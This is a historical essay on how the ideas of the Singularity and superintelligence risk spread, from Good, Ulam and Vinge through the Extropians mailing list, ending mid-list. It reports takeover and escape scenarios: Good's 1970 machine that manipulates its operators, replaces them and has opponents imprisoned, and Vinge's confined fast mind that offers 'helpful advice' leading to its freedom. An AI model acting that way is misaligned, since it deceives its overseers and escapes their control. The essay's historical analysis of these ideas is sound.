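# How the idea of the Singularity and of superintelligence risk spread in the 1990s and 2000s

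## What the Singularity and superintelligence risk meant before 1993

The Singularity is a hypothetical future point at which technology creates intelligence greater than humans' and life becomes radically unlike anything people have known. Writers have also used the word to mean accelerating technical change or a limit on how far ahead anyone can predict. A superintelligence is an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. Superintelligence risk is the danger that such an intellect would take control from humans, harm them or cause their extinction. In the 1990s and 2000s these ideas circulated mainly among futurists, science-fiction readers and transhumanists, who think humans can and should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Most of that discussion took place online.

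Stanislaw Ulam used the word "singularity" in his 1958 obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, in a passage about accelerating technological progress. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". In 1983 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used "singularity" for the creation of intelligences greater than our own.

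### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician was Irving John Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. Good gave talks on intelligent machines in 1962 and 1963 and turned them into a long paper, most of it about neural networks, memory and meaning. The famous argument takes up one paragraph. As Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, laid it out, it runs roughly as follows:

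1. An ultraintelligent machine is a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. After the first ultraintelligent machine, humans would thus never have to invent anything again, on condition that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

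Good's claim that such a machine could design better ones is hard to fault, because his definition covers every intellectual activity, including machine design. But an explosion also requires each improvement to make the next at least nearly as easy to find, and Good gave no reason to expect this. If each generation of machines gained only half as much as the one before, the gains would continue forever but never total more than twice the first. Good also did not estimate how long the explosion would take, and later writers disagreed sharply about this.

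In August 1962, the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, but thought that anyone who could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the money.

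Good half-jokingly valued such a machine at a "megakeynes", a million times what John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world, which an economist had put at 100,000 million pounds or more. Good set the value so high because the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. The paper began with Good's claim that human survival depended on building one early, and ended with the prediction that one would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century. But Good also wrote that the machine's value might be negative, and that humans might become redundant.

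People who quote the paragraph often leave out the proviso about docility. The condition is odd because Good expected humans to learn from the machine how to control it, so the machine would have to be cooperative before anyone knew how to make it so. Good (1959) was more direct about the stakes in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, writing that an "explosion" of machine design would lead either to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

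By 1970 Good had also considered the obvious safeguard, an off switch, in a passage that appears in Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012). Good imagined a machine that recommends its own operators, advises that they be well paid, and selects older men who do not worry about losing their jobs. It then replaces them with robots. It has its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people had to watch the "motivation" of the machines, as they do with politicians. He called for an association to study the question and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980.

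### Von Neumann's singularity and Vinge's

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero. Functions of complex numbers can have a worse kind, called an essential singularity. In any region around such a point, however small, the function comes arbitrarily close to every complex number, so it approaches no limit at all.

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used this term in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of his friend, who was one of the founders of computing. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in human life that came with it. These seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam described the conversation in a single sentence, and did not date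 it, make clear which of them chose the phrase, or mention intelligent machines. Von Neumann discussed machines that build better machines separately, in lectures of 1949, which lukeprog quotes. He argued that above a critical level of complexity automata could produce others more complex than themselves, and that the process could become "explosive".

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, by his own account first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He then published a piece of about 900 words on the idea in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, an American monthly that mixed popular science with fiction. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists it as his first published piece on the subject, and the *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction cites no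 earlier use of the word in this sense.

"We will soon create intelligences greater than our own," Vinge wrote in the column. Human history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole, and the world would pass beyond human understanding. Vinge argued that this made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible, a problem that Vinge thought already troubled a number of science-fiction writers. To set a story more than a century ahead, a novelist needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to remain intelligible.

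### Three meanings of one word

By this point, "the Singularity" could mean any of three claims, and people who argued about it in the following decades often meant different ones.

Von Neumann and Ulam were talking about accelerating change, and so was the science-fiction writer Marc Stiegler. In his 1989 story "The Gentle Seduction", a character explains the Singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up will overwhelm people. Faster change in medicine, communications and industry would be enough to cause this, without a superhuman mind. The claim also doesn't imply a catastrophe, since someone who accepts it may expect a period of strain or simply a great deal of progress.

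A limit on prediction is a limit on what people today can know. Vinge expressed this limit by comparing the Singularity to a black hole, and he still gave that comparison as the reason for the name in a 1995 interview with *Wired*, which Elon University keeps in a collection of early predictions about the internet. Someone who says that what lies beyond the Singularity is unknowable has no better grounds for dread than for hope. Taken strictly, the claim counts against any confident forecast, including a warning of extinction.

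The remaining meaning is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge came to insist on this meaning, both in the 1993 essay that made the term widely known and in a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. In the interview, he said von Neumann's notion was "not quite the same thing", because the fundamental reason for the Singularity was that technology would create something smarter than human. This meaning does not by itself imply danger, since a superhuman intellect might do as people ask or solve problems that they cannot, as Good hoped in 1965. Superintelligence risk depends on the further, contestable claims that the intellect's aims would conflict with human interests and that humans would be unable to correct or stop it.

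Later writers did not keep these ideas apart. The filmmaker Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, counts Good's explosion as the first of three definitions of the Singularity, although Good never used the word. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, treat "the Singularity" as a later name for what Good had described. The explosion is better understood as one mechanism by which greater-than-human intelligence might come about and then improve quickly. A person can believe in that outcome while doubting the mechanism.

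### Moravec, Drexler and the case for going ahead

Two books of the 1980s treated these ideas at greater length and in a technical setting. One was *Mind Children* (1988), by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In a passage that lukeprog reproduces, Moravec wrote that intelligent machines threaten human existence, and that machines merely as clever as people would have enormous advantages in any competition with humans. He nevertheless argued that there was very little choice but to build them quickly if human culture was to remain viable. Sooner or later a deadly virus would evolve or a large asteroid would strike, and in the long run the sun would expand. Moravec argued that a bigger and more diverse culture would be better at detecting and handling such dangers, and that because larger disasters come less often, a culture that grew fast enough would have some chance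 of surviving forever.

Moravec's argument concerns the survival of a culture, and the book's title suggests that he saw machines as its heirs, the children of human minds. A reader who cares most about the survival of human beings could accept all of his facts and still reject his advice. The argument also compares risks of very different urgency. The expansion of the sun is billions of years away, which leaves ample time to proceed slowly, whereas an epidemic might not.

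K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) was mainly about nanotechnology, by which he meant building things atom by atom with molecular machines called assemblers. Some assemblers would be able to copy themselves, so production could grow exponentially. Drexler expected artificial intelligence to speed up engineering design, and he discussed replicating assemblers and thinking machines together as threats to human life. He recommended preparing for these technologies because their benefits were very large and a country that held back would only leave the field to others. That same year, he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to encourage this preparation. The institute ran conferences and published a newsletter, and a following of engineers, students and enthusiasts grew around it. They were used to discussing both the benefits and the dangers of a technology that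 did not yet exist.

### Where "artificial general intelligence" came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" comes from this nanotechnology circle. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used it in the abstract of *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper for the Foresight Institute's fifth conference on molecular nanotechnology. His definition, as reproduced on Stack Exchange, covers AI systems that are at least roughly as complex and as fast as the human brain, can learn general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used for almost any industrial or military task that would otherwise require a human mind.

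Gubrud worried about war between states. Self-replicating factories, or military production under the full control of advanced AI, would let a country multiply its arsenal very quickly. Two roughly equal rivals would then each feel pressure to start building first, and once both were heavily armed, the side that struck first would have the advantage. This danger is not superintelligence risk in the sense defined above, because humans start the war and the machines carry out their orders.

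The phrase did not catch on until other people invented it again. Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin were looking for a title for a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. "Real AI" seemed too controversial. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that he emailed friends for suggestions, and that Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love the phrase but preferred it to "strong AI", which the philosopher John Searle had already used for the claim that a system that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. A few years later, somebody told Goertzel about Gubrud's paper. Fortune (2025) describes Gubrud only as "among the first" to use the term, and an earlier use may yet turn up. People who debated this kind of AI in the early 1990s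 had no settled name for it.

### Mailing lists and Usenet

Around 1990, two systems carried most long-running discussion between strangers on computer networks. One was the mailing list, which worked by email. A subscriber sent a message to the list's address, and a program forwarded it to everyone on the list. Replies sent to the list also went to everyone. People joined by writing to the administrator or to the program. The administrator could expel members, and the members could agree to keep their messages private. In 1991 the Extropians, a libertarian group of transhumanists, opened a list whose members made such an agreement.

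Usenet was more like a public noticeboard, divided into newsgroups named by subject, such as comp.ai for artificial intelligence and sci.nanotech for Drexler's subject. A person posted a message on a local computer, which sent it to neighbouring computers, and they passed it on until machines all over the network held copies. Readers didn't have to register centrally, so nobody knew exactly how many there were. Most sites deleted old messages after days or weeks to save disk space.

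Most people who could use these systems had access through a university, a government laboratory or a technology company, and the majority lived in North America. Some others dialled in from home by modem, to a local bulletin board or a paid service such as CompuServe. Tim Berners-Lee released the World Wide Web outside his own laboratory only in 1991, and there were no modern search engines, so newcomers usually learned of a list from a friend, a magazine or a newsgroup. Adding a reader cost almost nothing, and a few hundred people scattered over several countries could keep up a daily conversation that no single city could have supported. But because access was limited and people found lists in these ways, the idea mostly reached programmers, scientists and students who already liked this kind of speculation.

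### Hearing of the Singularity and regarding superintelligence as a risk

Evidence of how many people had heard of the Singularity is poor evidence of how many regarded superintelligence as a risk, and vice versa. A magazine's sales or a list's membership can at best indicate how many people encountered the idea. Finding out whether they thought it dangerous requires looking at what they wrote, what they gave money to, or how they answered when asked.

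People could encounter the idea of the Singularity without the idea of superintelligence risk, and vice versa. Readers of the 1983 column in *Omni* learned that greater intelligences were coming and that this posed a problem for novelists. Fear of machines was far older than the term "Singularity". lukeprog starts his timeline with Samuel Butler, who in 1863 called for war to the death against machines before they gained supremacy. The timeline also includes Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), in which robots wipe out humanity, and a 1951 text in which Turing expected machines to take control at some stage. Audiences of such works knew the danger as a story, but that doesn't show how many of them thought it might actually happen.

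Good himself held both views at different times. In 1998, aged 82, he received an award from the computer society of the IEEE, the engineers' association, and supplied a biographical note written in the third person. Nobody read it out at the ceremony, but Barrat later obtained a copy from Good's long-time assistant. In the note, Good returned to the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, on the survival of man, and said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

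## Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay

Vernor Vinge thought the Singularity was inevitable mainly because competition between nations would make it impossible to stop the machines, which was also Good's reason for despair late in life. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." He compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth.

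### Four routes and a thirty-year forecast

Vinge thought technology could produce greater-than-human intelligence in four ways:

- Engineers might build computers that were "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network might "wake up", together with its users, as a single superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves would count as superhuman.
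- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence. That is sound only if one route can fail without the others failing too, but he wrote that the first three all depended largely on better computer hardware. In notes written in 2003 and included in *Technological Singularity*, a reprint of the essay (Vinge, 2013), he added that the biological route also depended on hardware, though indirectly. A lasting stall in hardware would therefore delay all four.

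Hardware was also the basis of his forecast. It had improved along a steady curve for decades, and Vinge thought it was probably foolish to expect a machine with human abilities before hardware was as powerful as a brain. Nobody knew how powerful a brain was. In August 1992, at a workshop held by Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that such hardware was ten to forty years away. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons did far more computing than most people believed, in which case the machines might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, closing the smaller gap would take about fifteen years and closing the larger about fifty.

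The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising such things within thirty years. Vinge therefore gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. In 2003 he still thought this range was reasonable. As of late 2026, four years of it remain. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

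The reasoning was weakest on software. Hardware trends can be used to predict when computers will be powerful enough, but not when anyone will know how to program them. Vinge expected many false starts in programming, and concluded that machines would become self-aware only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He didn't estimate how long the false starts would last, so the 2030 limit was partly a guess.

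Vinge used an analogy with evolution to predict what would follow. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because every variation has to be tried out in the world. Humans can try things out in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond other animals, and would create still more intelligent minds in even less time. Developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come in the next century. The analogy is weakest for problems that thought alone can't solve. Drug trials and particle experiments take time, however quickly the experimenter thinks.

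### Competition, confinement and rules

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," even if every government understood the threat and was deeply afraid of it. He argued that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

One objection is that an advantage over rivals is worth nothing to a government that expects the machine to destroy its own people too. The best reply on Vinge's behalf is that nobody has to decide to build the final machine. Each step is a useful piece of automation that pays for itself, and none has to look fatal. Vinge himself expected the decisive event to surprise even the researchers, who might think they were only adjusting some parameters. His argument assumes that rivals can't reach an agreement and check that the others are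 keeping it, but he did not discuss whether they could.

Drexler had accepted that superhuman machines would threaten the human status quo, but thought people could physically confine them, or build rules into them, and examine their results safely. Vinge rejected both safeguards. Against confinement, he asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of thought for the prisoner would take the masters about 32 seconds. Over some years, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom. The masters could stay safe by ignoring all the advice, but people would build such a machine in order to use what it told them.

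Vinge had a different objection to rules such as the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories. He thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that human competition would favour the more dangerous models. This economic argument gives no reason why a builder without rivals could not accept the loss of ability.

Vinge called a prisoner who merely thinks fast an example of "weak superhumanity". He believed that "strong superhumanity", a difference in the quality of thought, would matter more, and doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even if it ran for a thousand years. He thought Good had understood the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, just as humans are not the tools of rabbits.

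Vinge wrote that the result could be "pretty bad". He named the physical extinction of humanity as one possibility, without estimating its probability, and thought it might not be the most frightening one. A superhuman civilisation would still have uses for minds of about human ability as components in its machinery. Some might only process signals. Others might resemble people, but with a single-minded dedication that would put a person of the 1990s in a mental hospital.

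Yet Vinge also described himself as a technological optimist, and he wrote at length about the best case, in which humans would become their own successors and could live as long as the universe lasted. Even this troubled him, because a mind that never grew would eventually repeat itself like a tape loop, and one that grew without limit might feel little kinship with the person it had once been. He concluded that the new era would be too different to fit the usual ideas of good and evil. Readers could reasonably take the essay as either a promise or a warning.

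Vinge thought people could still influence the outcome because they would set the initial conditions, much as a small push can start an avalanche, though it might not be clear which push was the right one. In the 2003 notes, he wrote that this influence depended on how fast the change came. In a "hard takeoff", superhuman control would arrive within a few hundred hours, which would make planning very difficult. A "soft takeoff" would take decades, perhaps more than a century, and leave time for careful experiments. The worst case he could think of was a hard takeoff during an arms race between two states.

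### Intelligence amplification

Vinge thought "intelligence amplification", or using computers, networks and interfaces to improve what people can do, was probably an easier way to reach superhumanity than artificial intelligence. It could start from the human brain, in which evolution had already solved the most difficult problems. It was also already under way, though most of the people doing it did not recognise it. He claimed that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get the maximum score on any existing written intelligence test.

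Vinge proposed projects including chess tournaments open to teams of humans and computers, software that would combine an artist's taste with a machine's ability to generate images, and ways to use a network without sitting in front of a computer. He thought the Internet was advancing fastest of all and might bring on the Singularity before anything else did. When he reread Good's 1965 paper for the 2003 notes, he found that Good had already proposed the mixed chess teams.

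Vinge had hoped to find a clearly safer path here but admitted that he had not. One early reader pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Humans have also evolved to compete with each other over millions of years, and Vinge allowed that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human one. He recommended the approach only because it might give people more options.

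### How it might fail to happen

Vinge's essay gives several ways he could be wrong. One is that thinking machines are impossible in principle, as the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued. But Searle accepted that a machine might behave exactly as if it understood, and denied only that it would really understand. Such a machine could still design better machines or escape from confinement.

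Another possibility was that the high estimates of a neuron's computing power were right. Hardware performance would then level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware. People would have very powerful computers but no Singularity. This would look like a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. The biologist Gunther Stent had predicted something similar in 1969.

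By 2003 Vinge thought he had left out the strongest objection, that people might never learn to write the software. He expressed it, half in jest, as a law that the maximum effectiveness of software rises in proportion to the logarithm of hardware power. If hardware power doubled at regular intervals, software would improve by only the same fixed amount each time, and there would be no explosion.

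He developed this into a talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), for the Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco organisation that promotes long-term thinking, on 15 February 2007. The talk described an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which ever larger software projects collapse. Customers who can't exploit faster chips stop asking for them, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, ends before chips reach any physical limit. In Vinge's scenario, elderly nerds in 2040 wander around their retirement homes asking where the Singularity is.

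Vinge sketched three possible futures after that. In "A Return to MADness", named after the doctrine of mutually assured destruction, environmental stress drives states back to nuclear confrontation, and a war ruins civilisation in a single afternoon. In "The Golden Age", the population declines peacefully and everyone reaches a high standard of living. "The Wheel of Time" is a cycle of disasters and recoveries, which he considered much more plausible than the golden age. In response to this uncertainty, he proposed building self-sufficient settlements away from Earth once the cost of reaching orbit had fallen by at least a factor of ten.

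In the talk, Vinge still called the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, a phrase that seems to count it among the good ones. Two years earlier, Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, had used almost the same words but added that the Singularity itself could be catastrophic. According to a summary by his host, Stewart Brand, Vinge was not convinced in 2007 that AIs would exterminate humanity, because they would be wise enough to keep people as a backup that could function without a network. When Brand asked how long the machines would be clever enough to kill everyone but not yet wise enough to refrain, Vinge replied, "About four hours." He may have meant it lightly, but with this answer he conceded that there would be such a period, without explaining why humanity would survive it.

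### What the novels and stories added

Vinge had been writing about enhanced minds since "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), in which a chimpanzee is the first subject of an intelligence experiment. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a few people come out of devices that have held them outside time and find that the rest of humanity has vanished. *The Singularity* (Brand, 1999) retells how they work out that inventions which once took years had begun to take months and then days, after which the record stops. Vinge never settles what happened, so readers experience the limit on prediction that his essay could only assert. In a 1985 afterword, he told readers that he expected the real event within their lifetimes.

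Vinge admitted in the 2003 notes that science-fiction authors had "a bag of tricks" for keeping superhuman machines out of their plots. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the laws of nature permit superhuman minds only in the outer parts of the galaxy. Researchers there wake a hostile one, which destroys whole civilisations. Vinge (2005) told computing professionals in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* that *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) takes place thousands of years after hardware and software stopped improving.

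Such novels reached people who would never have read conference proceedings, and *A Fire Upon the Deep* shared the 1993 Hugo Award, science fiction's best-known prize. But a reader can enjoy a story about a malevolent superintelligence in a distant part of the galaxy without taking it as a forecast. The novels did more to spread the idea by helping Vinge present it at a NASA symposium and in a magazine.

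### From a hotel in Ohio to the web

Vinge first presented the essay at the VISION-21 symposium, held at a Holiday Inn in Westlake, Ohio, on 30 and 31 March 1993. The sponsors were the Ohio Aerospace Institute and NASA's Lewis Research Center, where a volunteer group of scientists and engineers wanted a place to discuss far-off technologies. *Announcement and CFP* (Schilling, 1992) advertised the meeting in Usenet newsgroups on graphics and robotics and billed Vinge as a mathematician and the author of *True Names* and *A Fire Upon the Deep*. The sponsorship made the essay look more respectable, but did not mean that NASA endorsed its conclusions.

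The audience was small. The attendee list in the published proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), has 75 names from D to Z, mostly staff or contractors of the Lewis center. The notes on the discussion session with Vinge cover computer-aided sculpture and public access to the Internet, but contain nothing about extinction or confinement.

The closing panel came closer to the subject. Moravec, another invited speaker, expected fully automated companies to compete with one another and pay taxes that would support a retired human race. "We are out of the game," he said. Carol Stoker, a NASA planetary scientist, asked whether people really wanted to build machines that would put them out of business within fifty years. Myron Krueger, a pioneer of virtual reality, guessed that this wouldn't upset them much. When the moderator asked each speaker to wish for one technology, Vinge chose cheap freight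 to low Earth orbit.

The proceedings came out in December 1993, and depository libraries received them on microfiche. The essay reached magazine readers through Brand, the founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a counterculture guide to tools and ideas. Brand wrote that the Singularity had "haunted" him since he read *Marooned in Realtime*. He asked Vinge for an article for the catalog's successor, the *Whole Earth Review*, and Vinge replied that he had just given a paper on the subject. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a revised version of that paper, appeared in the winter issue.

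After that the text spread by copying. A notice at its head allowed anyone to copy, translate and distribute the whole article in any medium as long as the notice stayed with it. The magazine version permitted only noncommercial use. Copies appeared on a Carnegie Mellon University website and as a free e-book, and an AI news site republished the full text about thirty years after the symposium. Vinge also listed translations into Belorussian and Punjabi, but their addresses belong to a web-hosting guide and a discount-code site, so they are poor evidence of interest among readers of those languages. Nobody counted the readers of the web copies, but the notice let anyone share the argument with a friend at once, without finding an old magazine.

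### Vinge's forecast of how the idea would spread

Vinge expected radical ideas to spread ever faster as the Singularity approached. He recalled that when he began writing, a new idea took decades to enter the general culture, but by 1993 the delay seemed to be about eighteen months. He admitted that this might only be his imagination failing with age. The magazine version kept the general claim but left out the eighteen-month figure.

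The idea of the Singularity spread more slowly than that figure implies. It would have been commonplace by the middle of 1984, counting from the *Omni* column, or by the autumn of 1994, counting from the symposium. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, referred to thousands of conversations about the idea, but only "among those interested in the future". *The New York Times* profiled Vinge in August 2001. A user called mindpixel linked to the profile in *Vinge and the Singularity*, a post on Slashdot, which was a news site popular with programmers. The thread drew 163 comments.

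In December 2002 *Esquire* ran a brief article, and a subscriber to the Extropians' mailing list told the others about it as a sign that the idea was moving further into general culture. The science-fiction writer Charlie Stross (2002), in *Vinge in Esquire*, replied that *Whole Earth* was planning an entire issue on the Singularity, which he called "a sledgehammer assault on the barricades of ignorance". His phrase suggests that the idea was not yet common knowledge. *Whole Earth* ran out of money before it could print the issue. Nearly ten years after the essay, and twenty after the column, enthusiasts still treated a short piece in a general magazine as news.

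This is stronger evidence against the eighteen-month figure than against the general claim. Vinge expected ideas to spread faster as the Singularity approached, so their slow spread in the 1990s could just mean that the Singularity was still some way off.

The term also spread among people who did not use it, as Vinge did, to mean the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Brand reported in 1999 that a good many people, among them the computer designer Danny Hillis, had adopted it as shorthand for accelerating and converging technologies. He reproduced a 1994 slide from the defence company Hughes Aircraft, used in discussions of military contracting, that showed the Singularity as a series of new technologies arriving at ever shorter intervals. Brand himself called the Singularity "a frightening prospect", mainly because he feared that society would break apart as some people kept up with the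 pace of change and others fell behind.

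## The Extropians and their mailing list, 1988 to 2006

The mailing list on which enthusiasts greeted the *Esquire* article in 2002 grew out of a photocopied magazine. The magazine's founder, Max O'Connor, came from Bristol and studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford in the mid-1980s. While there, he became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American organisation that freezes people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. He then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy and met another graduate student who shared his interests. They called themselves Max More and Tom Morrow, and in 1988 they published the first issue of *Extropy*.

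They meant the title as the opposite of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. In the early 1990s, More settled on five Extropian principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order, the belief that free markets organise themselves and the state only hinders them (Hughes 2002, *The Politics of Transhumanism*). Because optimism was a founding principle, the Extropians were likely to pass on the idea of the Singularity as good news.

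### A magazine without money

More (2001) recalled in *Re-crafting the extropian image*, a message to the list, that the editors made 50 photocopies of the first issue of *Extropy* and gave them to whoever would take them. According to Extropy Institute, which More and Morrow founded around the magazine, *Extropy* then became a glossy publication that major bookshops sold from 1989 to late 1996. It ran to 17 printed issues. Goertzel (2000) wrote in *The Extropian Creed* that it had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the Web in 1997.

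That is the best figure for the magazine at its height, but it is imprecise. In March 1995 the institute had only about 360 paid-up members, according to McClellan's *The Tomorrow People* (1995). Either most subscribers never joined, or Goertzel's number includes copies sold in shops.

Hughes dates the institute's founding to 1992, but Cordeiro, a former director, gives 1990 in *The Principles of Extropy*. More had no capital, and the institute's office was upstairs in his flat. He couldn't pay his writers, he disliked chasing distributors for money, and he saw *Wired* arrive in Los Angeles with advertisements on the sides of buses. At the 1997 rate of $30 a year, 360 members would have brought in about $11,000. Paid membership peaked while the magazine was in print and had not recovered by June 2001. More thought that awareness of the ideas had grown enormously in the meantime, so membership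 figures are a poor guide to how many people knew them.

*Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997), a recruiting message for the institute, promised readers life extension, smart drugs, encryption, investment tips and advice on abolishing income tax. Machine intelligence came late in the list, between electronic money and experimental communities, and the message did not mention the Singularity.

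### The Extro conferences

The programmes of the institute's conferences show roughly when that changed. The institute held five between 1994 and 2001, all in California, and its *Conferences & Summits* lists their speakers and titles. At the first, in Sunnyvale in the spring of 1994, Moravec gave the keynote on "The Age of Robots", and other speakers covered ageing, cryonics and law without a state. In 1995 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave the keynote on Freud. No title at either meeting contained the word "Singularity".

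At the 1997 Extro conference, Minsky, Hanson and three others sat on a panel about whether AI would arrive as "Continuity or Singularity". Vinge spoke at the 1999 conference, which was mainly about life extension and genetic engineering. In June 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave a keynote called "The Singularity Is Near", and Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young AI theorist, joined a panel on "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence". The panel was the first Extro session whose title treated the safety of a superintelligence as a problem to solve.

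### How many people read the list

More and Morrow's circle opened the mailing list in 1991, and most members took part in the movement only through it. Hughes wrote that most people who considered themselves Extropians had never met another Extropian.

McClellan put the list's readership in early 1995 at about 500, besides the 360 members. Hughes wrote in 2002 that the list and its offshoots had attracted thousands of subscribers over a decade. Both can be right, because people came and went.

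Traffic on the list varied widely. The list statistics that Wilson (1994) forwarded in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23* show 24 messages from 21 people in late May and early June 1994, about three a day. This was a lull, and Wilson teased a former regular that the list had gone quiet since he left. The index for August 2000, *Extropians*, shows 1,633 messages, more than fifty a day. At the average length of the 1994 messages, that would fill a short novel every three or four days, and few subscribers can have read it all.

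The fullest count of the list's messages comes from a searchable copy of the archive that a programmer put online in March 2026 and announced in *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. The copy first held about 130,000 messages by 2,000 authors over some eight years, or about 45 messages a day and 65 per author. After a veteran of the list pointed out that it had continued on a new platform, the programmer added the later messages, for a total of 256,000 over 20 years. These counts leave out people who read the list but never posted. They also include messages on every subject from Mars to morality, so only some of the 2,000 authors may have written about superintelligence.

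### How the list carried the idea

Many people joined for other reasons. Regina Pancake, who worked for a company that made props for science-fiction films, told McClellan that she came through cryonics, after a car crash. Some members cared most about cryptography, and others about free-market economics. But someone who joined to discuss digital money also received the arguments about self-improving machines. This is probably the main reason the list spread the idea better than a list devoted to the Singularity would have at the time.

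The membership was small but unusually well placed. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* quotes Wikipedia's list of notable members, which includes Minsky, Kurzweil, Drexler, Hanson, Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the cryptographers Hal Finney, Nick Szabo and Wei Dai. In Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*, the writer Giulio Prisco recalls that Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks, mostly read without posting. With these members, a student with a modem could put an objection to people who wrote the books on the subject, though the names alone don't show how much each of them wrote or whether they agreed with one another.

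Members disagreed about what the discussion was like. *The Future Is Extropian* (2025) summarises an essay by the person who administered the list in 1996, who remembers direct criticism in good faith, bold but fairly disciplined speculation, and people being judged by the clarity of their arguments rather than their credentials. Hughes remembers abusive attacks on anyone who dissented, and women leaving because of an adolescent, hyper-masculine style of argument. Neither is neutral, since the administrator was claiming the list as the ancestor of Bitcoin and AI research, and Hughes wanted to win transhumanism away from libertarians and for liberal democracy. The two accounts are also compatible, because a confident young man might have enjoyed the same style of argument that drove someone else away.

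Newcomers could read a file of frequently asked questions. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Hibbert, Eder and colleagues, gave two definitions of the Singularity. In the first, more people produce more inventions, which support still more people, so progress speeds up until it nears physical limits such as the speed of light. The Singularity is the moment when progress is fastest, which is singular because it can happen only once. The second definition, which they attributed to Vinge, was the limit on how far ahead people can predict the future. They remarked that this horizon ought to recede as people approached it.

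Neither definition mentions danger or greater-than-human intelligence, which Vinge considered the whole point. Hibbert and colleagues also read the open ending of *Marooned in Realtime* hopefully, taking it to mean that people had "ascended" to a more sophisticated level of existence.

Intelligence does come into the answer about timing, which gives the most common guess as 2035. The strongest argument for that date ran roughly as follows:

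1. A brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with about 1,000 connections that can fire up to 1,000 times a second, which makes 10^17 bits a second.
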